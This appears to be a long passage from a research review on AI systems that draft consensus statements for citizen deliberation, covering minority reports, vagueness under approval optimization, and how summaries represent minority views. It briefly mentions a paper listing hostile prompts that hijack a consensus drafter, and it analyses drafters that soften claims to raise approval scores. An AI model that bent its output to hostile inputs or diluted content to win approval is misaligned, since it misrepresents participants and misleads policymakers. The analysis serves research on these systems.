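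In tests on three sets of drug reviews and one set of comments from an earlier Polis consultation in Bowling Green, PROSE's slates had average scores of 3.39 to 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.54 to 3.28 for the alternatives. One alternative, a version with exactly five statements of any length, did worse even though its slates were two to three times longer. Five statements were too few to cover the range of opinion, so some people were usually left with a statement that hardly fitted them.

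GPT-4o wrote the statements in these slates, predicted who would like them and, with a different prompt, gave the final scores. No human rated any of the slates. Boehmer and colleagues found a fairly low correlation between the predictions and the final scores. They take this as a sign that the test was independent, but it also means that at least one of the two reflected people's views poorly. The guarantee did not fully hold. When the researchers checked 100 alternative statements per dataset against the final scores, some group had a legitimate complaint for 5% to 19% of them.

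A word budget divides space fairly by group size but doesn't account for how much each group has at stake. If the 100 people in the incinerator example shared 100 words, the five neighbors would get five, enough to say "Don't put it near us" but not to explain why. Minority reports work better here because a small group can write a long one.

### Hardened camps and selective readers

One drawback of publishing disagreement is that people who join a named group and write its manifesto may find it harder to change their minds afterwards. The French convention offers some reassurance. Its president, Claire Thoury, told the Assemblée nationale that many members changed their minds during the process, often twice. But she was not a neutral witness, and nobody ran a comparable convention without opinion groups. Timing probably matters a lot. Jean-Noël Jourdan, the member who spoke for the supporters,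 said that participants had resisted polls and votes until they had worked out their positions. An AI drafter that asks for a yes or no at the start and then prints the result would record people's positions before they had worked them out.

A published dissent can also make a fringe view look more respectable than it is. Going by its table of contents, the French report gives about four pages to the case for assisted dying and about five to the case against, although 76% of members were in favor and 23% were opposed. By Boehmer and colleagues' standard, this is misleading. But readers who see those percentages in the summary are unlikely to think the members were evenly divided, and an unfamiliar argument may need more room than a popular one. Printing the percentages seems a better safeguard than limiting the space each side gets. For very small groups, organizers could list similar objections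 together.

The most practical worry is that officials will pick whichever view suits them, since a report with eight positions gives every politician something to quote. Low and colleagues tried ten ways of writing a single statement and found that none was best at both representing the participants and being useful to a policymaker. Policymakers who need to decide quickly may also have little patience for a map of disagreement.

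Yet selective quotation is easier to catch when the vote figures are published. In the minutes of the 2025 hearing, Jourdan says that the majority favored assisted suicide, with exceptions for people who could not carry out the act themselves. In the report, 28% voted for that option and 40% for a free choice between assisted suicide and euthanasia. He may have been simplifying for a short hearing, but any legislator with the report could have corrected him. They could not have done so if the report had contained only a vague consensus statement.

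Recording dissent will not satisfy every critic. The European Conservative, an opinion magazine, accused the convention of deliberately steering its debates against opponents of euthanasia. Castel, one of those opponents, told the committee that her side had at least half of the speaking time. Her testimony carries more weight than the organizers' would, and she could give it because the committee invited a dissenter to speak.

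### When the same AI writes the dissent

A model that toned down dissent in the main text may do the same if it also writes the minority report. Fish and colleagues had GPT-4o briefly summarize each person's answers before it wrote any statements, partly to prevent bias against particular writing styles. That precaution is sensible, but the summaries can also lose the anger or grief in the original answers.

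Switching to another model may not make opinions more distinctive. On Habermolt, opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike as those from the platform's own agents. Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions either. A model asked to "write the opposing view" is therefore likely to produce the standard opposing view, which may not be the one these dissenters hold.

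For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on one another's handwritten statements as well as on the AI's slate. Participants would adopt the slate only if no handwritten statement gave a large enough group of them a legitimate complaint. This check would catch a slate that misrepresented 20% of the people, but not one that misrepresented 5%.

The safest course for small minorities is to write for themselves. The 43 members of a citizens' jury on Sydney's nightlife wrote their entire 2013 report without consultants or editing, according to newDemocracy. Not everybody has the time and confidence to write, so a dissenter might reasonably want an AI's help with a draft. In that case the dissenters should have their own ratification vote, and the minority report should be published only if they agree that it states their view.

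## Does optimizing for approval make a text vague?

In the invented voting-age example, everyone liked the vague text slightly better than an honest report of the split. Those ratings were fictional, so they show only that dilution could happen. But there is reason to expect it in real systems, because every specific claim gives some readers something to reject, and a drafter rewarded only for approval can win those readers back by deleting or softening the claim. For example, some people who would reject "Lower the voting age to 16 before the next election" would accept "young people deserve a say".

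Suppose 90% of readers accept each contested claim, and a reader endorses a text only if they accept every claim in it. If the claims are independent, meaning that rejecting one doesn't make a reader more or less likely to reject another, then 0.9^k of readers will endorse a text with k claims. That is 59% for five claims and 35% for ten. A citizens' jury that requires 80% support could agree on at most two such claims, while one that requires a simple majority could agree on six. High thresholds help minorities block texts they strongly oppose, but they also give the drafter more reason to be vague.

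The independence assumption matters a lot, as these shares of remaining readers show:

| Contested claims | Independent objections | The same 10% object every time | A different 10% object each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 0% |

Political opinions tend to cluster, so real groups probably fall somewhere between the second and third columns. If one bloc rejects every claim, the drafter loses the bloc's approval with the first claim, and adding more loses no further approval. The drafter can then write a very specific text that overrides the bloc. Dilution is a bigger danger when objections are scattered across the group.

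The calculation is also too pessimistic, because people often put up with a sentence they dislike, and a specific promise or exemption can win readers as well as lose them.

If 90% of readers accept each of five independent claims, 59% will accept all five, whether there are 50 readers or 5,000. Group size matters when the drafter tries to please everybody. The chance that all five members of a small group accept a given claim is 59%, so they will often agree on something specific. For 100 people, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. The diversity of the readers matters whichever rule the drafter follows. If a more diverse readership accepts each claim only 80% of the time, 33% will accept all five.

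### What happens when people chase approval

The Habermas Machine's small-group statements were informative, which fits this arithmetic so far. Tessler and colleagues warned that large groups could get "short, bland statements", but this is still untested. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) likewise lists how longer inputs affect output quality as an open question. The "short" part of the warning may be wrong, because participants tended to prefer longer statements, and a drafter optimizing for approval could just as easily write something long and bland.

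Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) measured specificity directly in *Agora*. They asked 44 American students to write policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favor domestic job applicants. A language model predicted how much each of 90 real interviewees would support a draft, and the students revised their drafts to raise the score. The most popular proposals earned a $50 bonus. Some students could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while the others saw only the spread of predicted support.

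Both groups raised predicted support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%. Another model then graded the drafts for specificity, from 0 for no clear stance to 3 for several linked details. The students who heard reasons averaged 1.68 and the others 1.57, but this difference was not reliable. The students who heard reasons did acknowledge opposing views much more often, scoring 0.59 against 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that the approval score did not reflect.

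In interviews, one student who saw only the numbers described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Another, who could hear the reasons, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". One padded the text and the other cut it, both to find wording that fewer people would reject, so length is a poor guide to vagueness. Other students added detail. One addressed worries about skilled workers by proposing a higher minimum wage for first responders. Another added a subsidy for small businesses and found that the model did not respond to it.

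This is good evidence that some people who try to raise a score discover that vague writing helps, but not that most do, because only 12 students gave interviews. The support scores were predictions by GPT-4.1, so the students may have learned what raises those predictions rather than what people like.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes the best counterexample, which comes from a much harder setting. More than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part between April and July 2024. They wrote statements and voted on one another's. Software picked out the ones with support on every side, and a language model condensed them under instructions to preserve the participants' own words. Reviewers from each side checked the results before a final vote.

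The organizers judged statements mainly by their lowest level of agreement among Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. That rule should be very hard on specific claims. Yet at least 90% of each group supported all five joint demands to world leaders, and the top-ranked demand was an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. That rules out both continuing the war and keeping the hostages. (Another demand, for recognition of both sides' trauma, rules out much less.)

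In one case, greater precision even helped. Israeli Jewish participants had named justifying the October 7 attack as a red line, and people reviewing the results worried that this would stop anyone from discussing why the attack happened. They resolved this by distinguishing between justifying the attack, which means calling it morally right, and explaining its causes.

These were peacebuilders, though, not a cross-section of two societies at war. The demand for a ceasefire was specific but apparently not very contested among them. The case shows that a drafter can find concrete agreement where it exists, but not what happens when a group agrees on little.

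### Vagueness that comes from the model

A model's default writing style can also make a text soft, whatever the voting rule. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared advice from four inexpensive models with the top-voted human replies to 11,565 posts on a Reddit relationship forum. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far the wording favored leaving a partner over staying, the human replies scored 0.58 and the models scored between 0.20 and 0.40.

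The gap between the top replies and the models grew where people agreed, which suggests the models weren't cautious only because the cases were debatable. In 153 threads where at least 70% of the human comments favored leaving, often because of abuse or infidelity, the top replies scored 0.87 and the models between 0.34 and 0.57. Raising the consensus threshold from 50% to 80% of comments doubled the average gap from 0.17 to 0.34.

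This suggests that a drafter might hedge a group's view even when the group is nearly unanimous. But the models saw only the original post, not the comments, so they were not trying to express a group's view. The forum's voting also rewards bluntness, and van Nuenen uses the forum as a point of comparison, not as a standard of good advice. Caution can be sensible when a stranger has told only one side of the story. Asking the models to reply like forum members closed 38% of the gap between the models and the forum in recommendations to leave, so a drafter that reads everyone's opinions would probably hedge less, though perhaps still more than the group.

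Van Nuenen thinks safety training is one plausible cause of this default caution. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, so some of the caution may come from an earlier round of optimizing for approval.

Experiments on AI writing help have had mixed results. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who let a model generate much of the text than among those who had no access to a model. Participants chose how heavily to use the model, so the difference may have arisen because people without a firm opinion relied on it more.

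*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite in a much larger study. In it, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals and then edited AI versions of the same opinions. On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative.

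The difference may come from what the models were given. Röttger and colleagues gave the model each writer's position, and it sharpened that position. The happiness question included no position. A model drafting a consensus text receives several conflicting opinions and has no single one to sharpen, so it seems more likely to hedge. If all five members agreed, it might exaggerate their view instead. This is a guess, because neither experiment had a model write for a group.

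*Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that when language models rewrote personal narratives, the text became more abstract and lost connecting words that mark causes, such as "because". A dissenting text rewritten this way may lose its reasons more easily than its position.

Designers sometimes ask for soft wording too. When Chooi and colleagues had a model select a consensus statement, they told it to engage substantively with the topic but avoid "extreme or polarizing framing". Those instructions conflict whenever the substance is polarizing. An opponent of a proposal might want a vague result as well. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists hostile prompts for hijacking a consensus drafter, and some tell the model to argue that a proposal is too complex for a simple consensus.

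### When voters reward ambiguity

Politicians have faced the same temptation for much longer. Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, traces the theory to the economist Anthony Downs, who argued in 1957 that parties make themselves ambiguous to appeal to more voters. Tiemann's experiments suggest that ambiguity neither helps nor hurts a party when voters can see the range of positions it might take. When voters could not work out what a party might do, many avoided it.

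*Do voters prefer clear party positions over ambiguous ones?* (2023), a survey experiment on nuclear power, social housing and the economy, most clearly shows why dilution happens. Precise positions helped a party with voters who agreed with it but badly hurt it with voters who disagreed. A party that cares mostly about its supporters should therefore be precise, but a drafter that wants everyone's approval has more to lose from precision because it also needs the people who disagree.

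Voters also have to notice vagueness before they can punish it. The political scientist Roni Lehrer, interviewed for the University of Mannheim's *How Much Ambiguity Can Democracy Handle?* (2025), says that people almost unanimously ask for clear statements but often like vague ones if they don't notice the vagueness. They tend to spot contradictions and silence but overlook the vagueness of phrases such as "we need to address the issue". These are early impressions from a project that had not yet published its findings. They could explain why voters still preferred clear positions in the experiments that Lehrer and Jäger report in *Party Policy Ambiguity*.

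Vagueness was easy to notice in Kamala Harris's campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. Harris signaled opposition to private health insurance in a televised debate, and her campaign then obscured that position. LSE's *How ambiguity on healthcare may have cost Kamala Harris* (2021) reports a survey experiment suggesting that the ambiguity probably hurt her more than it helped among Democratic primary voters.

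People in a small drafting exercise have just written about the topic, so they should be fairly good at spotting an evasion. Someone using a phone to approve a summary of 10,000 opinions will probably be worse at it. In an election, a rival candidate can point out what a vague one has avoided, but in AI drafting the rival texts usually come from the same model, and if all of them are vague, nobody sees a clearer alternative.

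### Constructive ambiguity

Diplomats sometimes use deliberately vague wording, which they call constructive ambiguity, so that each party can accept a text without giving up its original position. CIE's *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking* says such wording has "papered over" fundamental disagreements between Israel and Arab states. But without it, the parties may not reach any agreement.

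The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 is the best-known success of vague wording. *The Good Friday Agreement* (2019) credits the deal with ending a conflict in Northern Ireland that had lasted nearly 30 years and killed more than 3,500 people. The text called on the parties to use their influence to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years, but it did not clearly settle whether the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had to begin disarming before its allied party, Sinn Féin, could join the new government.

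Soon after the Good Friday Agreement, The Independent called constructive ambiguity an "immensely valuable ingredient" of the peace process. A year later, The Irish Times' *North parties trapped by decommissioning ambiguity* described how the same ambiguity had caught the two key parties. The IRA did not begin to disarm until October 2001. The power-sharing government collapsed in 2002 and did not return until 2007.

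Mitchell's *Cooking the Fudge* links the ambiguity both to the persistence of this instability and to its eventual end. Republicans were also waiting for political and security reforms, so disarmament was not the only obstacle. Even if the vague wording caused much of the delay, nine years of unreliable government were far better than a return to war, and a text that settled which side had to act first might not have won enough signatures.

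The water agreement in the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan worked less well. In *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, Fischhendler (2008) used it to study how wording that helps close a deal can cause trouble later. A companion article (Fischhendler, 2008) notes that many treaties on shared resources are unclear about deliveries during a crisis. This treaty did not specify how the two countries would share a shortage during a drought. When a severe drought came in 1999, Israel proposed cutting its deliveries and a diplomatic crisis followed, although the treaty survived.

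Foday-Musa (2026), in *Ambiguous Provisions of Peace Agreements*, argues that vague provisions can make peace agreements harder to carry out and easier for opponents to wreck. Sierra Leone's 1996 Abidjan accord failed. A coup followed within six months, and the civil war lasted until 2002. It is hard to know how far clearer wording would have helped while armed groups were still prepared to fight.

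Ambiguity seems to give the parties more time when they can keep negotiating and no outside event forces an early answer. It is much riskier when it covers something bound to come up, as a drought was in the Jordan valley. A group that leaves a question open on purpose can reduce the risk by naming the question and saying who will settle it and by when.

In diplomacy, negotiators usually know which disagreements they have covered with vague wording. AI drafting lacks this important safeguard because the model can drop a dispute before people see a draft, so they may approve the text without knowing what was left out.

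General wording can avoid this harmful kind of vagueness if it still rules something out. "The state shall not punish anyone for their religion" mentions no particular faith but rules out many laws, whereas "Religion deserves careful consideration" rules out none. A lasting statement of values needs some generality because nobody can foresee every case. Like an incompletely theorized agreement, it can commit people to something without requiring them to agree on the reasons.

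### Scoring substance as well as approval

An obvious remedy is to reward drafts for being informative as well as popular, and Konya and colleagues suggest using a concreteness score. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) measures concreteness with a dictionary that rates about 40,000 English words from 1 to 5 for how tangible they are. It also estimates the number of ideas per ten words by counting verbs, adjectives and a few other parts of speech. Both measures are reasonable for describing texts but would make poor targets. A concreteness score could favor "families around kitchen tables", which commits nobody to anything, over "abolish the exemption", which is abstract but commits people to a lot. A drafter could also raise the idea count by calling a reform careful, balanced and thoughtful.

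Ravi and colleagues' scale is better because it measures commitments. The grading model's specificity scores closely matched those of human coders, although the comparison covered only 12 statements. The researchers used the scale to grade finished texts, so they did not test whether optimizing for it would improve a drafter.

Combining the two scores can also go wrong. If each claim keeps 90% of the remaining readers, a drafter that maximizes approval times the number of claims would choose nine or ten claims, with 39% or 35% support. It seems safer to set a minimum level of approval and pick the most specific text that reaches it. With a minimum of 60%, that text would contain four claims.

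The closest thing to a test is a follow-up experiment by Röttger and colleagues. They trained models to score drafts and choose ones that did not exaggerate the writer's position. This reduced the exaggeration, but writers accepted the chosen drafts less often. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position had no reliable effect. Scoring drafts for substance could also lower acceptance, since people may prefer the vaguer text.

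That is some reason to doubt remedies that rely on instructions. Boehmer and colleagues told their model to write "a single, clear stance" with a very high level of detail, and set a minimum length of eight or ten words, depending on the dataset. But their method produces several statements, each for people with similar views, so the task encouraged vagueness much less to begin with. A ten-word minimum also doesn't rule out vague statements such as "Everyone deserves a fair and balanced approach to this issue".

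### Requiring a text to rule something out

A group could instead reject any draft that doesn't rule out any decisions. To check, it could show the draft to outsiders, describe a few concrete decisions, and ask which ones the draft rules out. A draft would fail if supporters and opponents of lowering the voting age to 16 could both cite it in support of their side. Organizers could ask participants the same question before the final vote, so that people who approve a text know what they are giving up.

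This rule is still only a proposal, and it would need an exception for honest reports of disagreement. A statement that 60 people favor a change and 40 oppose it doesn't rule out either policy, but it does rule out the claim that the group agrees. The disagreement may be the most important thing for readers to know.

### Merging small groups' statements step by step

Tessler and colleagues propose their scheme of virtual tables partly to reduce blandness in large groups. They cite an earlier system that summarized books by summarizing passages and then summarizing the summaries. But a book summary doesn't need anyone's agreement. They acknowledge that their proposal still needs testing.

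The stages alone would not remove the pressure toward vagueness. Suppose each table keeps a claim only if all ten members accept it, and each cluster of ten tables keeps it only if all ten statements contain it. A claim that 90% of people accept would survive at about 35% of tables but in only about one cluster in 38,000, the same odds as if all 100 people were asked at once. If the drafter ignored lone objections instead, the claim would survive, but the drafter could erase a small minority's view at every table. Merging helps only if somebody finds a new compromise, or if the drafter reports claims that had wide but not universal support.

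Information may also get lost over repeated rounds. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes simulated discussions in which AI agents moved toward shared positions while facts dropped out of the conversation. No people were there to object, so a process in which participants check each stage could preserve more information.

The Israeli–Palestinian project gives a small example of how merging positions can lose detail. Before the joint dialogue, the three groups wrote separately about the future they wanted. Israeli Jews described two democratic countries with security and economic cooperation, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza wanted an independent Palestinian state, and Palestinian citizens of Israel wanted recognition of the State of Palestine. The organizers summarized the common ground as "independence". They intended this only as a rough label to build trust, and Konya and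 colleagues say it does not capture everything in the original statements. The much more concrete demand for a ceasefire and the release of hostages came later, when all three groups joined one dialogue and voted on the same texts.

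## Do minority views survive into the final text?

When the Israeli–Palestinian organizers shortened three visions of the future to "independence", every group lost some detail. A drafter can also cut more from some people's views than from others'. In small groups, minorities seem to keep their share of influence on average, but in summaries of a thousand opinions, their views are represented less well than other people's. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things.

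### Minority weight in the Habermas Machine

Before each Habermas Machine session, members rated how far they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues grouped members by whether they agreed or disagreed, even slightly, and called the smaller group the minority. Members started out divided in 803 of 1,047 discussions, or about 77%.

The researchers measured the minority's influence on the text with a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, in this case 768, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they encoded a plain yes, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and a plain no. They could then place every opinion and group statement on a line between the two.

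They modeled a statement's position s as a weighted average of the members' positions x:

s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

The minority's weight is the sum of its members' weights. Suppose three members write opinions at 1, the yes end of the scale, and two write opinions at 0. A statement at 0.6 gives the two a combined weight of 0.4, which equals their share of the group. A statement at 0.5 raises their weight to 0.5, more than their share. The researchers estimated the weights by regression, which finds the values that best fit many groups at once. They ran a separate estimate for each kind of split, such as four against one, and averaged the results.

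Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The standard error of 0.03 gives a range of roughly 0.30 to 0.42 for the revised weight, so the extra influence could be substantial or very slight. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement appeals to the majority, which leads the minority to write critiques that shift the text toward their views.

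The majority doesn't seem to have minded the revisions. In three sets of experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might favor whichever version they see last, so the researchers ran another experiment. All 245 participants wrote critiques, but the researchers gave the machine those critiques for only some of the revised statements. Groups ranked the statements revised with critiques higher than those revised without them.

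These results count against the fear that a system trained for approval will ignore whoever is outnumbered. But a text's position between yes and no is a crude measure of whether a view survived. In the invented voting-age example, the vague text (B) and the honest report of the split (C) would probably both land near the middle and so give the forty a good weight, though only C contains their objection. Deleting the majority's firm claims would also move a text toward the middle. So the rise from 0.29 to 0.36 could mean that revision added the minority's points, removed some of the majority's, or did both.

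Like a count of yes and no answers, the line misses people whose reasons put them in the minority. The drafter can drop an unusual reason without changing the weight. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier research on a similar problem, in which systems that summarize opinions may suppress minority viewpoints even when the summaries have much the same overall meaning. In their follow-up paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is imperfect because common ground often involves a new framing, not just a mixture of people's original opinions.

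Chooi and colleagues object that the result holds only on average. The average weight would also be 0.29 if minorities had a weight of 0.58 in half the groups and none in the other half. The Schulze method doesn't rule this out, so Chooi and colleagues prefer the proportional veto core, whose guarantee applies in every group.

They are right about what the design allows, but this isn't evidence that the machine's statements often left out minority views. The embedding analysis can't show whether that happened in a particular group either. The encoder's positions for individual opinions correlated at 0.64 with people's own ratings, which accounts for about 41% of the variation. That is accurate enough for an average over hundreds of discussions but too rough to judge one statement.

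### When the drafter never saw someone's opinion

DeepMind's earlier experiments left some opinions out entirely. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues had groups of five write opinions, but for some of the statements they gave the model only three or four of the five opinions, without telling the participants. All five members then rated the statements for agreement and for quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

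Bakker and colleagues wanted to know whether the model was using the group's opinions or just writing things that most people like. People whose opinions the model had not seen agreed with the statements 0.47 points less on average than people whose opinions it had seen (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), which suggests that it was using the group's opinions. Both sets of people rated the quality about the same, with a difference of 0.10 that could easily be chance.

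The experiment also suggests that omissions are hard to detect by asking people. Someone can find a statement clear and well argued even though it leaves out their view, so a question about quality will probably miss the problem. A question about agreement picks up some of it, but the effect on the average is small. If the model leaves out one person in five and that person's rating drops by 0.47 points, the group's average drops by less than 0.1 points, which an organizer who looked only at the average would probably not notice.

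Low agreement from one member doesn't prove an omission either, because it is common. On questions that divided the group, Bakker and colleagues' main system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in only 41% of cases.

The 0.47 figure probably understates the effect on a lone dissenter. About half of the questions did not divide the group, so many excluded people would have had someone else expressing their view. If half of those excluded lost nothing, the other half must have lost about 0.94 points.

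Members of a Habermas Machine group don't see one another's opinions, so they may notice when the model leaves out their own reason, but not when it leaves out someone else's. Organizers would do better to ask each person whether the text reflects their view and compare the answers of people on different sides.

### A thousand opinions in one summary

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, did ask people how well a text reflected their own perspective. They collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. Five language models summarized batches of these opinions. Then 4,500 new participants each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they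 would approve of policymakers using it.

The researchers used these ratings to train a small language model as a judge. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts the ratings that person would give the summary. The researchers then had 18 models write summaries and used the judge to score each summary against every opinion being summarized.

To study minorities, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the United States, and how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and counted those who said yes as a self-identified minority.

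They also looked for statistically unusual opinions, using a sentence encoder and a measure called the local outlier factor. For an opinion x, it is roughly:

LOF(x) = average density around the 20 opinions nearest to x ÷ density around x

Density is high where there are many similar opinions, so a score well above 1 means that an opinion has fewer close neighbors than the opinions around it do. On AI, the researchers compared people only with others who wrote about the same theme. On tariffs, they compared people only with others who took the same stance, and picked the 10% with the highest scores within each stance. This minority therefore consists of people with unusual reasons or experiences, who may well agree with the majority's conclusion.

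In nearly every comparison, the summaries reflected minority opinions less well than other people's. These are the gaps on the judge's scale, which runs from 0 to 1:

| Question | Self-identified minority | Statistically unusual opinions | Random group of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs (1,000 opinions) | up to 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.001–0.002 |
| AI and people's lives (1,000 opinions) | about 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.001–0.002 |
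| All ten questions (300 opinions each) | – | 0.036 | 0.001 |

The gaps are larger than they look because the researchers converted people's ratings of the summaries from a scale of 1 to 5 to a scale of 0.25 to 0.75. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about 0.64 points on the five-point scale, and a gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 points. The best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.05 to 0.1 in how well their summaries reflected people's views. The gap for people who identified themselves as being in the minority on tariffs was, at its largest, about the same size as this difference between models.

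Better models alone may not solve this. The average gap for unusual opinions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model tested, from GPT-5 to an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, though all the models were from 2025 or earlier.

Of the people who belonged to at least one of the two kinds of minority, fewer than 10% belonged to both, so a drafter that protected only one group would miss most of the other. One participant wrote that tariffs help restart conversations about race, which is a very unusual reason to support them, but did not feel outnumbered. Another, who was unsure what tariffs would do and wanted more data, felt outnumbered even though many others had written something similar. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models overlook the first kind of opinion because it is rare and the second because people express it with less confidence.

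The main weakness of this evidence is the judge. Its scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48), though much better than those of the best general-purpose model tested (roughly 0.20). Random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of opinions, as the tiny gaps for random groups show, but systematic errors would not. If the judge has trouble recognizing an unusual opinion in a summary, it will give that opinion a low score even when its author would be satisfied. The random groups can't reveal this problem because most of the opinions in them are ordinary.

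This makes the size of the gap for unusual opinions quite uncertain. The gap for self-identified minorities is harder to explain away, since many of their opinions were similar to everyone else's. The best check would be to show the summaries to people in both minorities and ask whether their views are represented.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the order of the opinions also matters, using two models and up to 1,000 opinions, and found no consistent advantage for any place in the list. The claim in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that order matters now looks weaker.

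### Fair weight and a worse fit

The Habermas Machine gave minorities at least their proportional weight, while Zhu and colleagues found that summaries fit minorities worse. Both can be true of the same text. Suppose that 71% of a group hold opinions at 1 on the line between no and yes, and the other 29% hold opinions at 0:

| Minority's weight | Position of the text | Distance from the majority | Distance from the minority |
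|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 (first statements) | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.36 (revised statements) | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A perfectly proportional text is more than twice as far from the minority as from the majority. Even with the extra weight minorities gained through critiques, the text is still much farther from them than from the majority. If people judge a text by how close it is to their own view, the minority will report a worse fit unless the two sides get equal weight regardless of size.

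If a text fits the majority's views better than the minority's, that doesn't by itself show that the drafter was unfair. But the minority may be unable to accept even a text that weights each view by its share of supporters. If five people in a group of 100 live next to a proposed incinerator and oppose it, a proportional text would give the other side 95% of the weight.

The number of people also affects what survives. The Habermas Machine's statements had about 25 words per member, while a 500-word summary of 1,000 opinions would have half a word per person. Such a summary has to omit almost every individual reason, and a reason that many people share is far more likely to stay than one that only a few gave. A minority stance held by 29% of the group should survive much more easily than an unusual argument. Zhu and colleagues also found that the average quality of the summaries stopped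 improving at about 100 opinions, so the models may not have made much use of the additional ones.

The Habermas Machine also let participants critique its drafts, and the minority's extra weight appeared only in the revised statements. Zhu and colleagues' models wrote each summary in one pass, and nobody could object to the wording. A large consultation could invite critiques too, but a model would then have to condense a thousand of them, and unusual ones could disappear again. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* examines another risk, that participants' inputs can steer a drafter against other people's views.

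DeepMind also trained its models for small-group drafting, while Zhu and colleagues used off-the-shelf models, so these studies can't show which difference matters most. Group size seems the most likely, because even an ideal drafter has to leave out most of what a thousand people write. But a group could choose openly what to leave out. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* proposes combining people's beliefs in a separate step before the model writes. An organizer could then apply a published rule, such as including every objection that at least ten people raised.

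### Predicting people unlike the training sample

Tessler and colleagues write in their follow-up that fairness requires the preference predictor to be equally accurate for everyone, but there are good reasons to doubt that it is.

If 70% of the people in a predictor's training data prefer text A to text B, and the predictor doesn't distinguish between people, it will make the fewest mistakes by predicting A for everyone. It will be right 70% of the time but wrong about everyone in the minority. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) compares ignoring differences between people, a common practice in AI training, to assuming a single user with the average preference.

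The Habermas Machine's predictor avoids this extreme because it takes each member's opinion as input. But it learns from examples how people with a given opinion react to a draft, and its training data will contain few examples of rare opinions. For people who hold those opinions, it is likely to predict the usual reaction.

A high average accuracy can hide poor predictions for a minority. A predictor that gets 90% of choices right for 80 people and 50% right for the other 20 has an overall accuracy of 82%, although it does no better than chance for the 20. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports accuracy for each user as well as the average. It counts people as minority users if the majority's choice matches their own less than half the time. In one dataset of eight simulated users, the majority's choice matched one user's choice 93% of the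 time and another's only 33%.

The software counts every ballot in the simulated election equally, but people whose choices the model predicts less accurately have less influence on the result. When two drafts compete, a correct prediction adds a vote for the draft the person prefers, and a wrong one adds a vote for its rival. Over 100 contests, someone whose choices the model predicts with 90% accuracy gets a net 80 votes for their preferred drafts. Someone predicted with 65% accuracy gets a net 30, less than half as much influence, and at 50% accuracy the net is zero.

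Several studies have found that models predict some people better than others. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built models of individual Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions and compared the models' answers with the same people's answers in 19 new studies. The average correlation was only 0.20. The models were more accurate for people who were educated, better off and politically moderate, and the models' answers varied less than real people's did.

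*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) likewise found that a model predicted average opinions best for moderates and less accurately toward either political extreme, though its accuracy was about the same for men and women. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* found that, in Brazil, models predicted policy choices more accurately for liberal and better-educated participants. Writing style may matter too, since *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models, which score texts during AI training, are biased against African American Language.

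In most of these tasks, the models had to guess people's views on a question from other information about them. That is harder than the Habermas Machine's task, so the machine's errors are probably smaller. Groups in a sample of 200 people chosen to match the British population also endorsed the machine's statements about as strongly as groups of online volunteers did. That is reassuring, but poor predictions for a small group could still fail to show up in the average endorsement, and Tessler and colleagues call for tests on particular parts of the population.

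A predictor can be about as accurate for small groups as for large ones. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a personalized predictor whose users fell into groups of very different sizes. Its accuracy was 65.2% when every group counted equally and 65.3% when every example did. But it was still wrong about a third of the time, and a predictor that is equally accurate for every group can still be too inaccurate to decide which drafts people see.

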